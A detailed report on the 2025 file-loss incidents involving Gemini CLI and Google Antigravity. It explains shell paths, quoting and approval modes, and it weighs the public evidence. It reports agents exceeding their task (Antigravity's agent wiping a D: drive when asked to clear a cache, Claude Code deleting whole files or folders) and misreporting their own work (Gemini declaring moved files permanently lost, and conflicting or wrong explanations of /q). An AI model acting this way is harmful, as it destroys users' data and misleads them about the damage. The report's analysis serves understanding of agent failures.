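# Gemini CLI and Google Antigravity: the file-loss incidents of 2025

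## How coding agents run commands on a user's computer

Gemini CLI and Google Antigravity are coding agents, programs in which a language model chooses commands and file edits, runs them on a computer and reads the results. Google released both in 2025, and within weeks of each release a user reported losing files. In July, a product manager wrote that Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. He later found them in the top folder of his C: drive, according to a comment on the discussion site Hacker News that quotes GitHub issue 4586, a public bug report. In November, an Antigravity user reported that its agent had emptied his D: drive. Understanding either case requires knowing how Windows works out which folder a command refers to, and how little information about the disk a language model receives.

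### The two tools

Gemini CLI came out on 25 June 2025. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a text window (or terminal) in which a user types commands. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, the announcement on Google's blog, described an open-source agent that ran the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Anyone with a personal Google account could use it for free, up to 60 model requests a minute and 1,000 a day. Mullen and Salva addressed the announcement to developers but also recommended the tool for content generation, research and task management, so the invitation reached people who do not use shell commands in their work. Willison (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, a weblog post of the same day, grouped it with two other "terminal agents", Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, released in April.

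Google followed with Antigravity on November 18, releasing it together with its Gemini 3 model (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*). Antigravity is a desktop application. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, at first took it for "yet another VS Code fork", a modified copy of Microsoft's code editor, but found its dashboard for managing agents more interesting. Google built Antigravity for Gemini 3 Pro, though users could also choose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS (TechBriefly, 2025). The preview was free on Windows, macOS and Linux.

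Google (2025) told developers that Antigravity's agents would "autonomously plan, execute, and verify complex tasks" across the editor, the terminal and a browser. *From Coder to Manager* (nqblog, 2025), written by a user after a week with the tool, compares using it to running a team of employees who take assignments, work in parallel and report back. A user who works this way sees fewer of the commands being run than someone working at a terminal.

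### One turn of the agent loop

The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot access the user's files directly. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output.

Suppose a user of Gemini CLI types "delete my old notes". The harness builds a prompt from the request, possibly with the earlier conversation and a list of the tools the model may call, and sends it to Google's servers. According to Google's overview of the program's architecture, the model responds with either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. The tool for running commands was called `run_shell_command`. Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, as it stood in early July 2025, lists three arguments for it: the exact command, an optional description to show the user, and an optional directory to run the command in.

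The harness next shows the request to the user and waits for approval. It then passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Windows has two common shells, the older cmd.exe and the newer PowerShell, and Gemini CLI used cmd.exe. The shell runs the command, and the harness sends the results back to the model as text. The model then either requests another command, and the process repeats, or writes a closing message to the user.

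According to Google, the harness returned the command, the directory, and anything the command had printed to standard output, which carries ordinary results, or standard error, which carries warnings and errors. It also returned any error message from the process and an exit code, the number a command returns when it ends. Zero normally means success. Google advised checking the standard error, the error message and the exit code to find out whether a command had worked.

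That advice is sound but limited, because an exit code only records whether the command met something it treats as an error. A command that successfully deletes the wrong folder still returns zero, the code for success.

The model has no other information about the disk. If it has not requested a listing of a folder, whatever it writes about that folder is a guess, however confident the wording. If it misreads the result of one command, its next command will be based on incorrect information about the disk. The usual remedy is a read-after-write check, which inspects the file system after a command to confirm that the intended change took place. On Windows, the command `dir`, which lists a folder's contents, is often enough. But Google's description of the loop includes no such step, so the model has to run another command to get the listing.

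### Working directories, paths and quotation marks

Here is a small D: drive. The notes that the user wants to delete are in the folder called "Old notes".

```
D:\
    Photos
    Work
        Old
        Old notes
        site
            cache
```

The top line, `D:\`, is the drive root, the folder that contains everything else on the drive. A full path such as `D:\Work\site` starts at the root and names each folder on the way down, so it refers to the same place wherever a user types it. A relative path leaves out the beginning, which the shell fills in from the working directory, the folder where the command runs. Two dots (`..`) stand for the parent folder, one level up.

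| Path in the command | Meaning when the working directory is `D:\Work\site` | Meaning when the working directory is `D:\Work` |
|---|---|---|
| `cache` | `D:\Work\site\cache` | `D:\Work\cache`, which does not exist |
| `..` | `D:\Work` | `D:\`, the whole drive |
| `..\..` | `D:\` | `D:\`, since nothing lies above the root |
| `D:\Photos` | `D:\Photos` | `D:\Photos` |

The second row is the dangerous one. A command to delete `..` removes one folder of work when run from the first location and the contents of the entire drive when run from the second. The text of the command is identical in both cases, so whoever writes or approves it has to find out the working directory some other way.

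An agent can easily lose track of its working directory, the folder in which a command runs. Gemini CLI ran each command in a separate process, which started in the project root (the folder the user had opened) unless the model supplied a different directory. In a terminal window, a person who types `cd ..` (for "change directory") moves to the parent folder and stays there until the next `cd`. In Gemini CLI, the change lasted only until that command line finished. If a model issued `cd ..` and then a deletion as a separate command, as a person might in a terminal, the deletion would have run in the project root instead of its parent folder, unless the model specified another directory.

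Spaces in a path can also cause trouble. The shell uses spaces to separate the parts of a command, so a path that contains one needs quotation marks around it, which programmers call quoting. The Windows command `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` extends the removal to everything inside, and `/q` suppresses the confirmation question. With quotation marks, `rmdir /s /q "D:\Work\Old notes"` deletes the folder the user chose. Without them, cmd.exe reads two folder names, `D:\Work\Old` and `notes`. It deletes the first, which the user wanted to keep, then looks for `notes` in the working directory and prints an error when it finds nothing there. The `Old notes` folder remains. Because the only error shown is about a missing item, a person or a model could easily conclude that nothing had happened.

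Google put the path in quotation marks in its command for removing traces of Gemini CLI from a Windows machine, `rmdir /s /q "%LocalAppData%\npm-cache\_npx"`. The quotation marks matter because `%LocalAppData%` stands for a path that normally includes the user's account name, which may well contain a space.

An agent's command can also pass through more than one program before it acts on the disk, such as PowerShell and then cmd.exe, and each program has its own rules for reading quotation marks. In 2026, users of Cursor, another coding tool, reported that misread quotation marks had changed the path of a folder into the path of a whole drive.

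### What each tool asked before it ran a command

By default, Gemini CLI asked the user before running any tool that could change files or execute a shell command. It showed the tool and its arguments, and according to Google, "the user must approve the execution". It might read a file without asking. A setting called `autoAccept`, which was off by default, let it skip the prompt for tools that Google considered safe. Even with the setting on, Google noted that shell commands "will likely still require confirmation". The configuration pages that describe this behavior are undated, but *Core concepts*, a later Google guide, gives the same default. It also lists a "YOLO" mode in which the agent runs every tool without asking.

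With its default settings, a copy of Gemini CLI installed in July 2025 should have shown the user each shell command and asked for approval before running it. How much protection this gave depended on how well the user could judge the command from its text, before either the user or the model could see its effect. To make a sensible decision about deleting `..`, for example, the user had to work out which folder `..` referred to at that moment.

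Gemini CLI had two further protections, sandboxing and checkpointing, both off by default. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a command can reach. Gemini CLI could sandbox its tools using Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, and Google called running without a sandbox "inherently unsafe". With checkpointing on, each time the user approved a tool that modifies the file system, the harness first copied the project's files to a hidden store in the user's home folder. The user could restore the files from this copy, called a checkpoint, but it didn't include files outside the project. Google's two examples of tools that modify the file system were the ones that write and edit files, and it didn't mention the shell tool.

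In Antigravity the user chose how much to see. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* defines three levels for terminal commands:

- Off: the agent never runs a command without asking, except for commands on an allow list that the user can edit.
- Auto: the agent decides, command by command, whether to ask.
- Turbo: the agent runs every command without asking, except for those on a deny list that the user can edit.

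That page is also undated, but Coding Blocks described the same three levels in a walkthrough from 2025.

Under Turbo, the deny list was the only part of the terminal setting that could still hold back a command. It worked by comparing words, so the user had to anticipate every way a command could be written. In macOS and Linux shells, an entry matched only commands that began with the same words. An entry for `rm -rf`, the usual Unix command for deleting a folder and its contents, would have caught `rm -rf notes` but missed the equivalent `rm -r -f notes`. Matching was looser in PowerShell, where the words could appear anywhere in the command as long as they were consecutive. Even there, an entry for `rmdir` would not have caught `Remove-Item`, PowerShell's own name for the same operation.

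It is harder to establish what Antigravity asked of a user who left the defaults alone. When nqblog described the set-up screen in early December 2025, it offered four choices, from "Agent-driven development", in which the agent rarely asks, to "Review-driven development", in which the user approves every step. Google recommended the one between them, "Agent-assisted development". That choice set terminal commands to Auto. Whether the installer also preselected it is unclear, but a user who followed the recommendation would have had no guarantee of a question before any particular command, destructive ones included. (A later tutorial, Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, tells newcomers to pick the review-driven option.)

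The same recommended choice set a second control, the review policy, to "Agent Decides". This policy governs what happens when the agent has a plan to show. Under Google's definition, "Agent Decides" means only that the agent chooses when to ask for a review, although nqblog took it to ensure that the agent would ask before attempting anything risky. Neither control required the agent to stop before running a dangerous command.

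Users could change the terminal setting while the agent was working, as Coding Blocks told its readers, but Google specified that the new setting applied only to new messages. A response in progress kept the old one. If a user saw a bad command scroll past under Turbo and switched to Off, the remaining commands in that response would still follow the Turbo rules.

By default, an Antigravity agent could view and edit files only in the workspace, which is the folder open in the editor, and in Antigravity's own data folder. Google defined this limit separately from the terminal setting and did not extend it to shell commands. Without a sandbox, a shell command can normally access anything the user's account can, which on a home computer usually includes every folder on a second drive.

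## Gemini CLI, July 2025: files reported deleted and later found

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. He described himself to readers as a "curious product manager", not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code, and started by asking Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move some files. He then could not find the files, and the agent replied that it had lost them.

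Gupta published an account titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files" and filed a bug report on GitHub, issue 4586. On 28 July, Vanlightly noted in *Remediation*, an essay on how agents recover from their mistakes, that the post was already gone. Readers on Hacker News had quoted much of it, though, and they argued over the commands in a thread there. The site frontpage, which republishes Hacker News discussions, carried the full thread in February 2026.

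### The session

Gupta ran Gemini CLI inside a separate test folder he had made, `claude-code-experiments`. The folder seems to have been on his desktop, since he later expected to find the results there. He asked the agent to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and to "move all the existing files within this folder to 'anuraag_xyz project'".

The request did not specify where the new folder should go. Vanlightly took it to mean a subfolder of the test folder, as did WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), but the agent chose the parent folder. The choice mattered later because a subfolder would have kept everything inside the project folder, where the agent's own file tools could reach it. One Hacker News commenter, pmxi, blamed the request itself, arguing that users should open a coding agent in a project folder and have it change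 only what is inside.

The agent first tried to rename the directory, but this failed. "It seems I can't rename the directory I'm currently in," it wrote, and then, "Let's try a different approach." Another commenter, nojs, had learned to distrust that last phrase from Claude, because it usually appeared when something had made the task impossible and the agent should have stopped to report the problem. Here the new approach seemed reasonable. The agent would create the folder and then move the files into it.

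Gemini CLI then ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, a command to make a folder one level above the current one. If the command ran in the test folder, the new folder should have appeared on the desktop.

The agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for every matching name, but the commenter clippyplz pointed out that on Windows this command moves only a folder's top-level files, not its subfolders. When the agent read the test folder afterwards, the files were gone and the subfolders remained. It had apparently not expected the subfolders to still be there, and it moved them with separate commands.

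The agent checked the disk after a command, but only the folder the files had been moved from. An empty source folder shows that files were removed from it, not where they went. Listing the destination would have taken one more command.

If Gupta had kept the default settings, he approved each of these commands before it ran. Their text contained little to object to, since none of the commands that readers quoted from the session deletes anything, and together they were a reasonable translation of his request.

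| Step | What the agent concluded | What the output supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the folder it was working in | It could not rename the folder from inside | The rename had failed |
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The new folder existed, one level up | The command had reported no error |
| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files were in the new folder | The files had left the test folder; the subfolders had not |
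| Separate moves of the subfolders | The new folder held everything | The test folder was empty |
| Moves back from the new folder, at Gupta's request | The files were gone for good | The agent could not find the new folder where it looked |

LatestLY reported that Gupta looked for the new folder on the desktop and in the file manager, double-checked the path, and found nothing. The test folder was also empty. He asked the agent to put the files back, and it repeatedly tried to move them out of a folder it could not find.

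The agent also searched more narrowly than it needed to. It insisted several times that it could "only see and interact with files and folders inside the project directory". That was true of its tools for reading and listing files, which, according to the Gemini CLI documentation, are confined for security to a root directory, usually the one where the user started the program. But the agent had just used the shell tool to send files out of that directory, and it could have used the same tool to list other folders, including the top of the C: drive.

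The session ended with the message that made the case famous. The agent wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and said that a review of its commands had confirmed its "gross incompetence". It said that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that the later moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It then wrote, "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data," and called the failure irreversible.

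Those statements are inconsistent. If the files were in an unknown location, a wider search might find them. The agent wrote as though it had looked everywhere, but it had only failed to find the files in a few places, and nothing in the session had shown that the loss was irreversible.

Commenters disagreed about how useful a message like this is as evidence. chowells argued that asking a model why it had done something was pointless, because it would only imitate a person giving an answer. Another commenter, gpm, agreed that models can't examine their own reasoning but pointed out that they can reread the transcript, including parts that some programs hide from the user, and make a quick guess at what went wrong. On gpm's view, the message was a guess based on the same incomplete record that had misled the agent. The guess that the moves had sent the files somewhere unexpected was correct,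 but the transcript didn't show where they had gone.

### The overwrite explanation

Gupta's post included a technical explanation of the loss. He acknowledged that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and that the section was "analyzed and written with the help of AI". He invited experts to correct it, and several readers did.

According to this explanation, `mkdir` "almost certainly failed", so the folder never existed and each file moved there overwrote the one before it. For example, if the test folder holds `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and there is no folder called `project` one level up, the command `move a.txt ..\project` moves `a.txt` up a level and renames it `project`. Moving `b.txt` the same way replaces that file, and moving `c.txt` replaces it again, leaving a single file called `project` with the contents of `c.txt`.

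This is partly correct. The `move` command also renames files, and O'Reilly's *move*, a reference entry on the command, notes that the destination for a single file may include a new name. The Linux command `mv` works the same way. A commenter who used it to move a single file to a folder that did not exist got no error message and an exit code of zero, which indicates success. A person or an agent who mistypes a folder name can therefore rename a file by accident and see no error.

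The explanation breaks down when it extends this to `move *`, which handles all the files in one command. Two commenters, layer8 and Ukv, wrote that Windows refuses to do this when the destination is not a folder, and stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." That would have been an inconvenience for Gupta, but the files would have stayed where they were. (Linux refuses as well, as another commenter showed by trying it.)

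If each file had replaced the one before, the last should have survived under the name `anuraag_xyz project`. Both clippyplz and Ukv expected to see it on the desktop, but clippyplz found no sign of a file or folder with that name in the commands' output, and thought this was "the smoking gun."

By default, the Windows `move` command also asks the user before it replaces an existing file, according to Microsoft, unless it runs from a batch script, which is a file containing a list of commands. A commenter called fireattack tried it and got the prompt. The user can switch the prompt off with `/y`, and Microsoft notes that a setting on the computer, the `COPYCMD` variable, may already have done so. The agent might have been running its commands from a batch file, as layer8 suggested, but that would only have removed the prompt. The error about several files and a single destination would still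 have stopped the command.

Gupta's post cited Microsoft's documentation for the behavior, but three readers followed the link and could not find it described there. The post also said the renamed file would end up in the current folder, although a path that begins with two dots leads to the parent folder. Another commenter, crazygringo, attributed this to a typo. Neither mistake disproves the explanation, but together they suggest that nobody had tested the command.

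The critics disagreed with one another. llm_nerd said that a wildcard move to a missing folder creates the folder and that this was "easily verified", while layer8 and Ukv expected an error. Others in the thread accepted Gupta's explanation and blamed Windows for having such a command.

In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, the entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the log that Gupta attached to his bug report as a "full powershell conversation". Google says Gemini CLI passed its commands to cmd.exe on Windows, so PowerShell was probably just the window in which Gupta had started the program. Which shell ran the commands makes little difference to the argument. According to Microsoft, when PowerShell's own command, `Move-Item`, receives several files and a destination folder that doesn't exist,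 it gives the first file the folder's name and then shows an error because that name is now taken.

| Who describes the move to a missing folder | What the command would do | What Gupta should have found |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's post | Rename each file over the last | One file on the desktop, the rest destroyed |
| layer8 and Ukv | Stop with an error | All the files still in the test folder |
| llm_nerd | Create the folder and fill it | All the files in a new folder on the desktop |
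| Microsoft, on PowerShell | Rename one file, then show an error | One file on the desktop, the rest still in the test folder |

Gupta found an empty test folder and nothing new on the desktop, which matches none of these. All four assume that the path led to the desktop. The evidence is much easier to explain without that assumption, because the files had gone to an existing folder in a place where nobody had looked.

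Some commenters had already suggested similar explanations. Ukv guessed that `mkdir` had worked, since it reported no error, but that the path pointed somewhere unexpected. Perhaps the program was running from a link to the project folder, so that going up one level led into Gemini's own program files. gwynforthewyn wondered whether a sandbox had blocked access to the parent folder, although the sandbox was off by default. daxfohl had earlier suggested that the program deleted the files because their destination lay outside the project, but later decided that they must still exist, possibly in the "root folder", and wrote, "I'd keep looking for them."

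### The files in the root of the C: drive

That advice turned out to be good. The last comment in the thread, by the user suttontom, links to and quotes a reply by Gupta in issue 4586: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." Gupta apologized for the alarm and thanked another GitHub user, amensel, for flagging the matter. He attributed his earlier certainty to Gemini CLI's responses and the later "analysis" of the session by Gemini and Claude, which he said had "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole".

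The reply probably dates from late July or early August 2025. The copy of the thread from 7 February 2026 labels suttontom's comment as six months old, and Gupta must have written his reply before then. His post had disappeared by 28 July, which would fit with an early correction, although he may have taken it down for other reasons.

If suttontom quoted Gupta accurately, the overwrite explanation is wrong. Overwriting would have left a single file on the desktop, but Gupta wrote that he had found "these files" and that they were "in the C:\ root". The recovery does not show whether `mkdir` worked. The command may have created a folder called `anuraag_xyz project` at the top of the C: drive. Or it may have failed, and the moves may then have put the files loose in `C:\`, a folder that exists on any such drive. Gupta's wording fits both possibilities.

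The cause of the detour is just as uncertain. The agent may have been wrong about its working directory, since the same path leads to `C:\` from any folder directly under `C:\`. Something may also have altered the path before it reached the shell, as misread quotation marks did in Cursor in 2026. Any evidence for either explanation is circumstantial.

The rest of the sequence is better supported. The commands moved files from the folder where Gupta kept them to an unintended location. The agent then failed to find them and declared them permanently lost, and for a time Gupta believed it. His wording suggests that he probably got everything back, but he did not say so explicitly, and the evidence for the recovery as a whole is suttontom's comment.

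In suttontom's opinion, the incident "never actually happened" and Gupta had invented the story. This is too harsh, because Gupta reported what the agent had told him, admitted that he didn't understand the commands, and asked to be corrected. His own revised view, that the bug was "still valid from a user experience perspective" but "obviously not nearly as severe", is closer to the evidence. Although the files survived, the agent failed by misplacing them and again by telling Gupta to give up on them.

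The second failure also appeared in another case that month. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the production database used by his live application. According to Vanlightly, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Vanlightly, writing before or without knowledge of Gupta's correction, used the two cases to argue that agents need better ways to repair the damage they do. In both cases, the user was better off ignoring the agent's assessment of the damage. Lemkin did so on his own initiative, but Gupta seems to have done so only after a stranger on GitHub prompted him.

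### How the report of a deletion spread

The claim that Gemini CLI had destroyed the files became more definite with each retelling. The agent wrote in its closing message that `mkdir` had "likely" failed, and Gupta wrote in his analysis that it "almost certainly" had. WinBuzzer dropped the qualification and reported that "the folder was never created" and that the command had permanently deleted all but one of the files. All three versions relied only on the observation that the new folder was not on the desktop.

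Mashable was more careful about the mechanism, which it attributed to Gupta's blog post. But its quotation of the agent's message, as Slashdot reproduced it, skips from the silent failure of `mkdir` to "I cannot find your files." The ellipsis omits several lines, including the statement that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. WinBuzzer left out the same statement. That part of the message was the closest to the truth, and a reader who saw it might have asked whether anyone had searched the rest of the disk.

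Much of the discussion assumed the files were lost and turned to who was to blame. Slashdot readers mocked Gupta for working without backups or Git, the standard program for keeping earlier versions of code. Others replied that companies were marketing these tools to people who would not know to use Git. Google's announcement of Gemini CLI recommended it for more than programming, which supports their argument.

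Commenters on Hacker News spent more time discussing whether the fault was unique to Gemini. Gupta had ended his post by saying that he was ready to pay for Claude, "an AI that doesn't accidentally delete my files". Several Claude Code users replied that it had deleted theirs. When gpm asked it to remove one function from a file, it deleted the whole file with the Unix command `rm`. Another user, dkersten, watched it empty a folder of database code to redo a task already marked as finished, and got the explanation that it had seen files there and so deleted them. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the thread gave figures for how often either tool did this. But they describe actual deletions, and nobody has shown that Gupta's session deleted any files.

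*Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, reports that Gemini CLI deleted a folder named after Claude. Its author suspected hostility toward a competitor and claimed to have screenshots. The post may retell Gupta's case or describe a separate one. Nothing in Gupta's session supports the suspicion. He had asked the agent to move the contents of his Claude-named folder, and its commands were an attempt to do so.

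Two organizations that track AI incidents also recorded the case as a loss. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry dated 25 July, covers both the case and a security problem that researchers had found in the same program, and reports "irreversible data loss". The OECD, an intergovernmental body, marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to take it as an official view.

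Entry 1178 in the AI Incident Database, which has a human editor, words the claim more cautiously. It states that Gupta "reported" the permanent deletion of his files and that the moves "allegedly" overwrote all but one. That accurately describes what he said in July 2025. The entry is based on a single news story, from WinBuzzer, but the editor's notes also direct readers to issue 4586, where suttontom found Gupta's correction, for the details. The entry did not mention that correction in June 2026, and the database's page of incidents involving Gemini CLI still had the original wording on 27 July 2026. Slashdot's copy of the Mashable report also had no correction that month and still stated that only the last file had survived.

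## Google Antigravity, November 2025: a request to clear a cache empties a drive

A man reported on Reddit, under the name Deep-Hyena492, and in a YouTube video that Google Antigravity's agent had emptied his D: drive when he wanted it to clear a cache. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates the incident to 27 November 2025, nine days after Google released Antigravity. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), which draws on an interview with him, identifies him as Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer from Greece. He withheld his surname because he did not want a permanent link to what could "become a controversy or conspiracy against Google".

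### From a server restart to an empty drive

Tassos told The Register that he was not a developer and knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He was building a program for photographers who have to pick a few good pictures from a large number. The user would rate each image, and the program would sort the images into folders by rating.

At some point the app malfunctioned and its server needed a restart. The server was a program on the user's own computer that ran the unfinished app so that he could try it out. Such a server keeps a cache, a folder of prepared files that it can rebuild if they are missing. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) gives `.vite` as an example of the folder the agent should have removed. Vite is a common tool for running web apps during development, and deleting its cache normally only makes the next start slower.

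Accounts differ on who suggested deleting the cache. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that Tassos asked the agent to delete it. According to Landymore's *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, Tassos said in the video that the agent had told him the cache had to be deleted before the server could restart. Both accounts may be right if the agent proposed the deletion and Tassos approved it. In either case, he had agreed to delete only the cache folder.

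He then found the D: drive empty and asked the agent whether he had ever allowed it to delete everything there. It answered, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." It added that it was looking at the logs from an earlier step, and that the `rmdir` command meant to clear the cache had apparently "incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive".

The fullest version of the exchange is in 3DTested's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure*, apparently a copy of a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware. When Tassos replied that he had lost everything, the agent said it was "absolutely devastated" and explained the deletion again in different terms. It also advised him to stop using the drive, try data recovery software and perhaps hire a professional.

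This was reasonable advice, because Windows marks a deleted file's space as free without immediately erasing the contents, and recovery software can sometimes read them until new data replaces them. Tassos tried a program called Recuva. 3DTested reported that it recovered no images, videos or other media, while How-To Geek reported that it failed to recover most of them. No outlet reported what kind of disk he had. Solid-state drives often clear freed space soon after a deletion, so if he had one, that could explain the failure.

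It is also unclear which model generated the command. The Register and How-To Geek correctly called Antigravity "Gemini 3-based", but users could switch to other companies' models, and no coverage reported which one Tassos had selected. Gemini 3 Pro is the most likely, since Google built Antigravity around it.

### What `rmdir /s /q` does

The command in the reports is `rmdir /s /q d:\`. Microsoft documents it under its shorter name, `rd`, which does the same thing.

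On its own, `rmdir` removes only empty folders. If the folder contains anything, even hidden files, the command stops with the error "The directory is not empty". With the `/s` switch, it also deletes folders that have contents, but Windows first asks for confirmation. The `/q` ("quiet") switch, which works only with `/s`, skips that confirmation. Microsoft warns users to move or back up important files before using `/q`.

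| Command | When the folder has files in it | Asks first? | Files go to the Recycle Bin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rmdir D:\Work` | Refuses | No | Nothing is deleted |
| `rmdir /s D:\Work` | Deletes everything | Yes | No |
| `rmdir /s /q D:\Work` | Deletes everything | No | No |

When the folder is `d:\`, the command deletes everything on the drive. Windows cannot remove the root folder itself, so the D: drive still appears on the computer but is empty. This danger was already known. Anonymous (2012), in *what happens when i enter rd c:\ /s /q on cmd?*, asked about a C: drive on Microsoft's support forum and was told that the result would be "pretty catastrophic".

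In its second message to Tassos, the agent wrote that because the command used `/q`, "it bypassed the Recycle Bin and permanently deleted files". How-To Geek repeated this, and TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* went a little further, taking the switch to mean "no file recovery". Both are wrong, because according to Microsoft's documentation `/q` only turns off the confirmation prompt.

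The Recycle Bin could not help recover the files, because it collects files that people delete in the Windows graphical interface. In a support note for Windows 95 and NT 4.0, Microsoft recommended deleting files from a command prompt to avoid the bin. The note concerns the file-deletion command `del`, but `rmdir` also bypasses the bin. The files would have been just as hard to get back if the agent had left out `/q`.

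A user who believed what the agent said about `/q` might block commands containing it and wrongly assume that any other deletion could be undone. Leaving the switch out might not have protected Tassos either. A confirmation question would have appeared, but in a shell that the agent was operating, and an agent that believed it was clearing a cache would probably have typed "Y".

### Which command ran

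How-To Geek and the AI Incident Database both print the full command, but the database may have taken it from How-To Geek. The database entry, created in March 2026, is based on two news stories, and only How-To Geek's contains the command. How-To Geek credited Reddit for its story but did not say whether the command came from a log, the agent's messages or another user's comment.

The agent's messages, as quoted in the press, mention `rmdir`, the `/q` switch and the root of the D: drive, but do not include a complete command. The missing `/s` can be inferred from Microsoft's rules, since `/q` has no effect without it and `rmdir` alone would have failed on a drive with files on it. These details are enough to reconstruct How-To Geek's version of the command, except for the exact text of the path, which contained the error.

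Several paths would have had the same result. `d:\` is the root of the drive, and a single backslash means the same thing if the working directory is on D:. Two dots refer to the parent folder, which would also be the root if the command ran in a top-level folder. Each path would suggest a different mistake. A model that wrote `d:\` named the wrong target, whereas one that wrote `..` might have misidentified the working directory.

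The agent's two explanations conflict on whether the model wrote the wrong path. In the first, the command it ran had "incorrectly targeted" the root, which suggests that it did. In the second, the command "was critically mishandled by the system", which suggests that the model wrote the right path and some program changed it before it reached the disk. How-To Geek presented "a path parsing error", a version of the second explanation, as established, but nobody has published anything that establishes it.

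To decide between them, someone would have to compare the command the model sent to the harness with the command the shell received. If the model's command already ended in `d:\`, the model was at fault. If it ended in something like `D:\PhotoApp\.vite`, the software around the model was at fault.

The `/s` and `/q` switches belong to cmd.exe. In PowerShell, `rmdir` is another name for `Remove-Item`, which does not accept them. So if the reported switches are right, cmd.exe carried out the deletion. If Antigravity was using PowerShell at the time, the command had to pass through both shells, with the risk of misread quotation marks that Cursor users reported in 2026.

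Readers had a simpler version of that theory within days. In a Hacker News thread that tamnd started, the commenter ggm summarized the prevailing view on Reddit that the agent had left out the quotation marks around a folder name with a space in it. That alone would not explain the emptied drive, because cmd.exe would split an unquoted `D:\Photo App\.vite` into `D:\Photo` and `App\.vite`, neither of which is the root of the drive. Something else would have had to cut the path off directly after `D:\`.

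### How strong the evidence is

Tassos published a video and screenshots of his conversation with the agent. According to Windows Central, the video ran for 11 minutes and was meant partly to show that he was not a Google competitor trying to cause trouble. The Register contacted him and got a consistent account. This is good evidence that his drive was empty and that Antigravity's agent wrote that it was to blame.

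It is weaker evidence of what emptied the drive. A video recorded afterwards shows an empty drive, which would look much the same whatever the cause. The agent confessed in reply to a question worded as if it had deleted the files, and language models often accept the premise of a question. The agent said it had consulted its logs, and it mentioned a particular command, which makes that claim more believable. But it also misdescribed `/q` and gave two incompatible accounts of the error, so its summary of a log is not a reliable substitute for the log itself.

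Readers wanted to see the log itself. In the thread that tamnd started, eviks complained that the Reddit post was another long conversation with an AI "without an actual analysis and the command sequence that resulted in this". Another commenter, akersten, noticed that most of the agent's responses broke off mid-sentence. No independent examiner is known to have looked at the computer. Google told The Register that it was investigating, but did not at that point confirm or dispute the cause.

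Some readers doubted the story. Under the article on 3DTested, a commenter using the name "theverge" had watched the video and was "very skeptical this happened via AI", and kealii123 thought the story was probably fake. Neither gave a reason. Tassos volunteered that he had turned on the riskiest setting, had copies of most of his files, and still loved Google and used all its products. None of this makes the story more damaging to the company, which counts somewhat against a hoax. By then, other Antigravity users were also reporting on Reddit that they had lost files.

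The agent probably did delete the contents of the drive, with an `rmdir` command that reached the root. The evidence for deletion is stronger than in the Gemini CLI case, where the quoted commands only moved files and the agent merely failed to find them. Unlike a move, `rmdir` has no destination folder where the files might later turn up. How the path was written is unknown, and so is the cause.

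### What he lost

Many headlines overstated the loss. Landymore and OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* both reported that the agent deleted an "entire hard drive", as did PiunikaWeb (2025) in its opening sentence. Tassos described losing a partition, a section of a disk that Windows treats as a separate drive with its own letter, and he used the word "partition" in the title of his video. His C: drive, where Windows is normally installed, evidently survived, since he kept using the computer to question the agent and run Recuva.

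According to The Register, Tassos said on Reddit that he had already backed up most of the lost files to another drive. Several accounts omit this. Windows Central concluded that the drive's contents seemed to be "gone forever", and How-To Geek reported that he had lost everything on the partition. Landymore contrasted him with the Replit customer who got his database back, writing that Tassos "wasn't so lucky". These statements are true of the D: drive itself, but they would leave a reader thinking that a photographer had lost his life's work, when he permanently lost only what he had not yet copied. Nobody has published a figure for how much that was.

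Outlets also disagreed about his occupation. TechRadar and 3DTested called him a developer, as did Google's spokesperson, and Windows Central called him a "casual developer". The Register, which had asked him, reported that he was not a developer, as did the OECD in its AI-generated summary. The label matters because it is easier to blame a professional programmer for letting software run commands unseen than a photographer trying out a product aimed partly at amateurs.

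The OECD summary also describes the tool as "bypassing safeguards". Nothing in Tassos's account supports this. He was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, so the agent had no approval step to bypass.

### Turbo mode and the question of blame

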